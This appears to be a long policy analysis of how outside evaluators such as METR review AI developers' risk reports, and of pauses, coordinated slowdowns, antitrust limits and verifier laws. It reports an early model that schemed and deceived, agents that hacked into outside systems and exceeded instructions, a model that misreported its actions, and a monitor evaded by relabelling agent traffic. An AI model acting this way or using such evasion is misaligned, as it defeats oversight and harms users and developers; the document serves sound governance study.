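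The rights that Anthropic gave METR in October also improved publication terms. In Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. This was days after Reuters reported on the control that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted. The coverage may have helped, but evaluators were also pressing for better terms at the time.

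### Corrections to Anthropic's risk reports

METR has had a more visible effect on what Anthropic writes about its own models. In October 2025 it reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, answered written questions and arranged interviews with key employees. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), both Anthropic's report and the review went through several revisions. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Some of the remaining issues were new, so the totals don't show exactly how many Anthropic fixed.

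Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR found them small, clearly marked and justified on balance. It recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted evidence about how its models differed in capability, and the final report included more on this. METR agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic had released Opus 4 five months earlier, so the exchange improved the public explanation of a decision it had already made.

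The next major disagreement was about whether AI could automate AI research. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR received additional non-public material and, in a review published on 8 May, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

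METR objected partly to a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model, criticizing its small sample, its coarse answer options and how the company had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More importantly, Anthropic had overlooked in its report the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence since the model's release, including METR's own tests, suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the work.

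The evidence that Anthropic left out of its public report mattered more here than the redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, but that Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

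METR published two versions of the May review, one of the report as it first received it and one covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. This was sensible, because readers who saw only the second might have thought Anthropic's original argument was sounder than it was. But the review could hardly have delayed anything, since Opus 4.6 was already on the market and Anthropic's staff had been using the stronger Mythos Preview since February.

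Some critics think reviews like this one do harm. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. Experts have warned of human extinction but cannot agree on how likely it is or how to make advanced AI safe, so the essay argues that caution should be the starting point. The May review gives this objection some support. Anthropic's argument failed, but METR had found other evidence that the risk was very low, so the company could still cite METR's agreement. Under a stricter rule, Anthropic would have had to produce that evidence itself before release. But no law had placed the burden of proof on Anthropic, and without the review the public would not have known that the company's argument was weak.

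### The November assessment

METR's next project at Anthropic examined how much AI was already speeding up the company's research, a question the February report had neglected. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. It is unclear whether the May criticism also played a part.

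The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether.

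METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

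Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, again with much uncertainty. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which some employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, but the company's heavy redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration in public. METR said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Outside experts might have been especially useful in interpreting this evidence, but they could not see it. METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

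McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In his full reply, published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them as protecting commercial secrets and avoiding helping rivals go faster. He described the assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic announced in October. That separation probably explains why the redaction rights were so much broader than the ones the company had promised the embedded evaluators.

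Even so, METR told the public something important that Anthropic had not. On the same day, it published a review of the company's August risk report, having read both the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

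A figure of 1.97 is below 2, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a much lower one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Outsiders could have discovered the discrepancy only with access to the private version, and METR could report it only because it had some right to publish. This is perhaps the best evidence that publication is worthwhile even when redactions are heavy.

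The assessment also changed some expert opinion. TheZvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building ever better AI) that many readers now expect faster progress. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. The public models alone did not clearly show this acceleration, so the scores of unreleased models added useful evidence.

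McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis and new steps to strengthen safety and security. In his reply, he did not mention holding back any model. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, while METR was still at work, so he cannot have been responding to the published findings.

### Warnings before a launch

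Public examples of an outside evaluation changing a launch date are hard to find. The closest is probably Apollo Research's 2025 test of an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had encountered, and advised Anthropic not to release it internally or externally. বং-সময় সংবাদ's *অ্যানথ্রোপিকের এআই গবেষকদের প্রতি ঝুঁকিপূর্ণ কৌশলগুলি প্রদর্শন করে*, a Bengali version of an Axios story, reports that Anthropic included Apollo's notes in the safety report on the finished model. Company executives said the finished model was safe after further changes and precautions.

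The advice may have contributed to those changes, but developers usually keep improving an early version anyway, and there is no sign that Anthropic moved the launch. The public read Apollo's warning only when Anthropic announced the finished model, so public pressure could not have caused the changes. At most, Anthropic may have worked harder on the problem because it knew it would publish the warning.

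The evaluator METR made recommendations about the experiments that OpenAI used to assess the dangers of its gpt-oss models. In October 2025, METR published details of these recommendations and of OpenAI's follow-up. Anyone could already download the models' weights, so publishing a serious objection at that point could not have undone the release.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview based on its own findings, which shows that a finding can limit a release without a veto when the developer believes it. Developers have more doubts about an outsider's finding, and the current science leaves them plenty of room to disagree. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. A developer can make the same point about a finding it would rather not act on, and may well be right.

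### How publication could delay a release

A published finding can affect a launch only if people learn of it in time. Most of METR's findings at Anthropic and elsewhere became public weeks or months after the situation they described.

| What METR examined | Situation described | Publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue deployment risk at four companies | To 16 March 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 9 weeks |
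| Anthropic's February report on automated research | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Anthropic's August report on automated research | Models as of 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 16 weeks |
| Acceleration of research at Anthropic | To 29 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 1 week |

The November assessment was by far the most current, and it was also the one from which Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. These facts are probably related, because evidence about how a company is building its next model is useful both for deciding whether to delay that model and to the company's rivals.

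*Customers* could delay a release by refusing to buy until the developer fixed a fault. This might work for a flaw that exposes a bank's data, because the bank would suffer the loss. But METR's reports mostly concern dangers inside the developer, such as rogue agents or research that moves too fast to control. A customer that refused to buy over these dangers would have to go without the model, while everyone would share the benefit of a safer developer. There is no public sign that any customer delayed buying because of METR's reports.

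*Courts* would probably act later still. Someone who sued over harm from a model could use a published warning to help show that the developer knew of the danger, and the prospect of such a lawsuit might make a developer hesitate before launch. A judge might also order the company to produce the unredacted report. To stop a release, someone would have to persuade a court that the harm was likely and imminent enough to justify an order, which would be difficult when experts dispute the danger. None of the METR cases shows courts playing any of these roles.

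*Regulators and legislators* have at least paid attention. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September about incidents involving AI agents. After the November assessment, TheZvi endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought legislators should ask for the full METR report. A subpoena would get around the redactions but would not by itself delay a model's release. The Belfer study found one case of binding action among 211 adverse findings, which suggests that governments seldom do more than take note. They may lack the legal power to do more, or may have chosen not to. ETV Bharat notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

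*Staff* may be in a better position to act, because they know about a planned launch before outsiders do. An engineer who reads that METR found the company's safety argument inadequate could raise the matter with managers, refuse to work on the launch or go to the press. METR recognised the value of information from staff when it asked, in its 2025 review, whether any Anthropic employee had blown the whistle over the risk report. But employees can lose their jobs, as three safety researchers at OpenAI recently did, and they may often agree with their company that the risk is acceptable. In the METR cases, staff cooperated with evaluators, but there is no public example of employees using a published finding to delay a release.

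*Boards* are the most direct route because they can order management to wait. They can also see material that the public cannot. A published finding gives directors an outside opinion to compare with management's, and makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody warned them. Any resulting argument would normally happen in private, so the lack of a public example is weaker evidence here than it is for customers or courts.

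The November findings gave Anthropic's directors a specific issue to raise. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra went further and thought, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Neither opinion obliges Anthropic to act, because the policy leaves that judgment to the company's executives. McCandlish said the company's forthcoming report would explain where it stands against the policy.

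## Can AI companies bind themselves, or one another, to wait?

A company's own board can delay a release without negotiating over access or redactions. How firmly this power binds the company depends on who appoints the people who hold it and who can take it away.

### Who can order a delay inside each company

OpenAI has the most formal arrangement. Its Safety and Security Committee at first only made recommendations, and Sam Altman was a member. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 Altman left the committee and it gained the power to delay a launch until OpenAI had addressed the committee's safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Fortune (2025) reported that it had four members and could halt releases. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, has since added Paul Christiano, who has worked at CAISI.

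The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and the Foundation alone appoints the directors of the for-profit company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the company must consider only its mission in safety and security decisions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reached agreements with OpenAI that confirm the committee's power, so the company could not quietly drop it. According to the news agency UNB, Kolter does not sit on the for-profit company's board, but he can attend its meetings and see all safety-related information.

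Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had delayed releases, so its power is more than a formality, although a committee can also order a delay that management already wanted. The committee also depends on staff to tell it what is wrong with a model. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

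At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can normally decide whether to release a model without approval from the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, the trustees chose their own successors, but a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The scaling policy is easier to change because the company writes it. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, summarising a report by Axios, describes how Anthropic revised a promise to delay models that could cause a catastrophe. It would now delay such a model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The promise therefore lapses once a rival catches up, when a delay would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

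Google DeepMind's published safety framework, as it stood in 2025, required an internal body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of any model that had reached one of the framework's danger thresholds. Google picks the members of these internal bodies and can rewrite the framework. Of the three companies, only OpenAI has put a power to stop releases into an agreement with public officials.

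### What voluntary delays have cost

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its own tests, not an outside order. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, quotes Dario Amodei's later estimate that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei has an interest in stressing the sacrifice, but the company did forgo most of the sales its best model could have brought in, though its staff used the model throughout.

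Project Glasswing, Anthropic's security programme for the model, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft as partners, which are also large potential customers. On 5 June Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown among the leading developers but did not pause alone, and four days later it released Claude Fable 5, according to a timeline by The Next Web. Anthropic was thus willing to give up some revenue while it built better filters, but not to stay behind its rivals indefinitely.

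Other delays followed embarrassing incidents. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites. Within about a week, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns.

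Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra fell short at staying within what users had authorised and at telling them what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on the trade-off that a model more careful about its limits may give up too easily when a task gets hard. Astra gave up less than earlier models. OpenAI had commercial reasons to wait, because an agent that oversteps its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. It announced the delay the day before AI executives were due at the White House. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

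Anthropic's next delay came without a preceding incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he gives the main reasons as better protection of the weights against theft and better alignment, or how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

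Outsiders can't easily check any of this. They never saw the original November date and won't see when training starts. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The best outside evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. According to Tech Trenches, the company told investors in the prospectus that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new base model for more than a month. The blog's author believes the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to confirm the dates, if they are allowed to publish them.

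The cost is just as hard to measure. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces index funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The delay barely affected current products. Anthropic had released new models in September and on 9 November, ten days before its stock market debut.

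Some of the other steps are probably more expensive. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It also postponed some launches while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and delayed full internal deployment of one advanced model to test it further and strengthen monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies.

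### Why one company rarely waits for long

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a model ready to launch, but both models need three more months of work on their safeguards. Each company can wait or release now. The table scores each outcome for each company from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| **A releases** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

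If B waits, A scores 3 by waiting and 4 by releasing first and taking B's customers. If B releases, A scores 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing. A does better by releasing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore release and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty can change the result. Suppose the two companies promise to wait, and a company that breaks the promise has a probability *p* of being caught and losing *F* points. Releasing gains one point whatever the other company does, so waiting is the better choice when *p* × *F* is greater than 1. If nobody can check whether a company is waiting, *p* is close to zero and even a large penalty has little effect. This is one reason it matters that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's six weeks.

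The scores may be wrong, however. A company that thinks a premature release could be disastrous for everyone, itself included, might rank waiting together above releasing first. It would then wait if it were confident its rival would too, and the companies would need reassurance more than penalties. Amodei's public position is close to this. He wants every leading developer to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

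RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, put illustrative numbers on this reasoning. If a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it builds the technology quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, it will expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. Every company can believe this about itself, but they cannot all be right.

Amodei thinks competition can also reward caution, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In the table, a good reputation raises the score for waiting. Reputation seems a plausible reason to publish a risk report, which costs little, but a less plausible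 reason to give up months of sales.

TheZvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which leads others to race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, TheZvi also questions Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, because Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out or why it would then stop.

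### Coordinated pausing

Companies that will not wait alone could agree in advance to wait together. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a five-step scheme for doing this.

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
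2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, does not release it, and does the same with similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already on the market and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure, from the developer, a public announcement or a third party, and pause work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
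5. Developers resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme rules out publishing a frontier model's weights because of the second step. Alaga and Schuett also advise developers to plan for pauses by finding other work for their computers and not promising release dates.

The scheme leaves the hardest definitions open, including the threshold for failing and what counts as a "similar" model. The threshold has to be high, because a pause is so disruptive, but not so high that dangerous models pass. For example, Mythos Preview's ability to exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems might well have counted as a failure. Anthropic would then have stopped training it, and every rival with a similar model would have had to stop as well. A rival a few months behind would argue that its model was not similar yet, and could use the pause to catch up.

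Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, from the loosest to the strictest. In the first, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it. The pauses of August 2026 roughly fit this version, except that OpenAI and Anthropic each responded to incidents involving their own models. In the second, developers agree with one another to pause under stated conditions. The agreement could include penalties, but somebody would have to detect violations. In the third, one auditor tests the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

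The stricter versions change the scores in the table more. Experts seemed open to the idea early on. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But it is easier to agree that a developer should pause because of its own model than to agree to pause because of a competitor's.

### The White House Accord

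The companies' broadest joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump unveiled on 29 September 2026. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the one-page document. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

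The signatories commit their companies to four layers of control. First, internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment, and keep them from hacking into systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees the process and receives the internal and external reviewers' reports.

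None of these layers obliges a company to delay a release. The board committee is supposed to ensure that the company addresses any problems, but the Accord sets no threshold for a dangerous model and no deadline for a fix. It also does not give the committee the explicit power over launches that OpenAI's committee has. Trump called the document "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It might still lead to binding rules, since the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A board committee that receives an outsider's report would also find it harder to let a launch go ahead without asking questions.

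The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If they used those meetings to agree on when to release their models, they could be breaking the law.

### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most cooperation between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. They condemn some agreements without this weighing, including price fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction on output, and that a safety justification would then probably not save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which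 the society had defended as protecting public safety. Companies would face much less antitrust risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable.

Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, accusing them in a complaint filed on 18 September of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on slowing down and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him.

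The plaintiffs will have to show that this exchange was an agreement and not just four executives stating similar opinions. They also cite an open letter from July in which employees of the leading companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs treat that pressure as a good thing, although it is the problem shown in the payoff table. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety reasons, and object only to "collective restraint".

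Amodei had foreseen the difficulty, and in the September essay he asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start talking. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI and Anthropic may partly be talking about different things, since sharing test results carries less legal risk than agreeing on a pace.

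The request met with suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said companies seeking both new regulation and an exemption were asking for barriers that would protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because the companies that would agree to slow down would also gain if nobody could overtake them. Even a partial release can raise antitrust concerns. CEI, a free-market think tank, cites antitrust experts who think the Project Glasswing coalition "risks violating Section 1".

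Many antitrust specialists would prefer guidance to an exemption from antitrust law. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of experts about an agreement to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and several pointed out that the agencies can already tell companies in advance how they view a specific plan, the Department of Justice through business review letters and the FTC through advisory opinions. One panellist noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted frontier models to be regulated before release, rather than an exemption or reliance on the companies' good intentions.

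Guidance would probably be enough for some of what the companies want to do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources, and companies can do all three while choosing their own launch dates. The two agencies set a precedent in 2014, when they said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this statement may not settle whether companies can lawfully coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

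On that reading, a developer whose model failed a test could probably warn its rivals, as Alaga and Schuett propose, but agreeing in advance that all of them would then pause would be much riskier. Guidance would not stop private plaintiffs from suing over such an agreement. Congress could create a safe harbor, which Lawfare discusses for safety collaboration, but it would have to cover agreements to pause as well as research. A legal duty to pause would largely avoid the problem, because companies would not need to agree with one another to obey it.

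## Should a private evaluator be able to stop a release?

If a law or contract obliges a developer to pause when its model is too dangerous, someone has to judge whether it is. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have much of the relevant expertise, but they can only advise and sometimes publish, not stop a release. Several proposals would give them more power. Under some, an evaluator's finding would stop a release by itself, while under others it would require the company's board or a government official to decide whether to stop it.

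### Contracts, shared auditors, certificates and referrals

A developer could sign a contract promising not to release a model until a named evaluator approves it. The contract would list the tests, and an arbitrator could settle disputes about them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such a promise. Alaga and Schuett point out that in many countries it is hard to force a party to carry out a contract, so a determined developer could break its promise and pay the penalty. If the penalty were $50 million and a month's lead over rivals were worth $500 million, paying would be cheaper than waiting.

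Rival developers could instead hire one auditor between them, a version of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett consider particularly promising. If any developer's model failed a test, they would all have to pause, and only the auditor could let them resume. Everyone would face the same tests, and a developer that failed would fall less far behind its rivals. But a single judgment could cost several companies billions of dollars, and Alaga and Schuett expect developers to hesitate before giving one auditor that much power. If each company chose its own auditor, a company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test, because the leaders would have to stop too. Separate contracts with a shared auditor might look less like a cartel than a direct agreement would, though a court could still infer that the rivals had agreed among themselves.

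Legislators could also license private verifiers. The law could then require a verifier's certificate before sale, as the EU does for many medical devices, or reward developers that obtain one.

An evaluator could refer a serious finding to someone who must decide how to respond. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends taking serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board or another oversight body, and the most serious to a government body if the company does not address them.

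| Arrangement | Who acts | On what finding | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval required by contract | The evaluator, by withholding approval | The model fails tests named in the contract | An arbitrator, or in practice the developer, by paying the penalty |
| Jointly hired auditor | The auditor, by triggering a pause | Any participant's model shows a sufficiently dangerous capability | Nobody, unless a developer breaks its contract |
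| Certificate required by law | The verifier, by refusing the certificate | The product or developer falls short of the legal standard | A public authority or court, if the law allows an appeal |
| Certificate rewarded by law | The verifier, by refusing the certificate | The same | The developer, by releasing without one |
| Referral | A board or regulator | The evaluator reports a serious risk | The board or regulator, by letting the release go ahead |

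### Verifiers in American law

Fathom, a US nonprofit, has done most to promote licensed verifiers, which American bills call independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under an early version of California's SB 813, companies could have volunteered for certification in exchange for some protection from liability, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 offers less protection. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that if someone sues over harm from a model, the company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register from 2029 and bars them from evaluating their own earlier work. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, so they can still release a model without asking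 a verifier. Newsom has since ordered a study of whether to place verifiers inside frontier companies, with recommendations due by 16 November.

Other states have gone no further. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission notes that House Bill 628 would have the attorney general regulate verifiers but would not require anyone to use them. A Minnesota bill would also license verifiers. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a Virginia measure on verifiers as enacted, but Tech Jacks Solutions points out that it only orders a feasibility study.

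The most ambitious proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Its verification rules would apply to developers that, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff. At least every six months, the verifier would send its findings to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the proposed fixes were adequate.

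None of these steps would hold up a release. If the verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The referral clause sets no deadline for the Secretary's decision. If the verifier found a developer's safeguards inadequate but saw no imminent catastrophic risk, it could only say so in its reports. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to push companies to fix inadequate safeguards earlier.

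The bill's future is uncertain. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

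### What a private evaluator can offer

Private evaluators can find things that an official who only read documents would probably miss. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, it found that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it was no longer monitored. METR thought that some of the flaws it found would have been very hard to spot without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

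An evaluator already working inside the company can also act quickly, because it does not have to negotiate access or learn how the systems work after an incident. It can also check whether a fix still works after the next change. METR and Redwood Research planned two days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation but needed six. If a launch is a week away, four extra days could determine whether anyone outside the company understands the danger in time.

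These are good reasons to have expert inspectors on site, but those inspectors need not be private. The same paper cites US nuclear plants, which each have at least two resident government inspectors, and slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without a federal inspector present. The main advantage private evaluators have over a government, then, is staff who already understand frontier models, and a government could try to hire those people.

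Constant presence also has a drawback. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that embedded auditors find it hard to criticise a company once its staff have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". It would help if colleagues from outside the company reviewed the embedded team's findings, but these reviewers would still depend on what the team chose to tell them.

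### Approving a model is harder than objecting to one

An evaluator has a harder job if a release requires its certificate than if it has a power to object. It can object once it has good evidence of one serious danger, but before approving a release it needs reason to think that it has not missed any.

A scale of four AI Assurance Levels makes this difference clearer. Brundage and colleagues describe the levels in work led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit, and give rough costs that they call highly uncertain.

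| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled prompting; any deliberate concealment |
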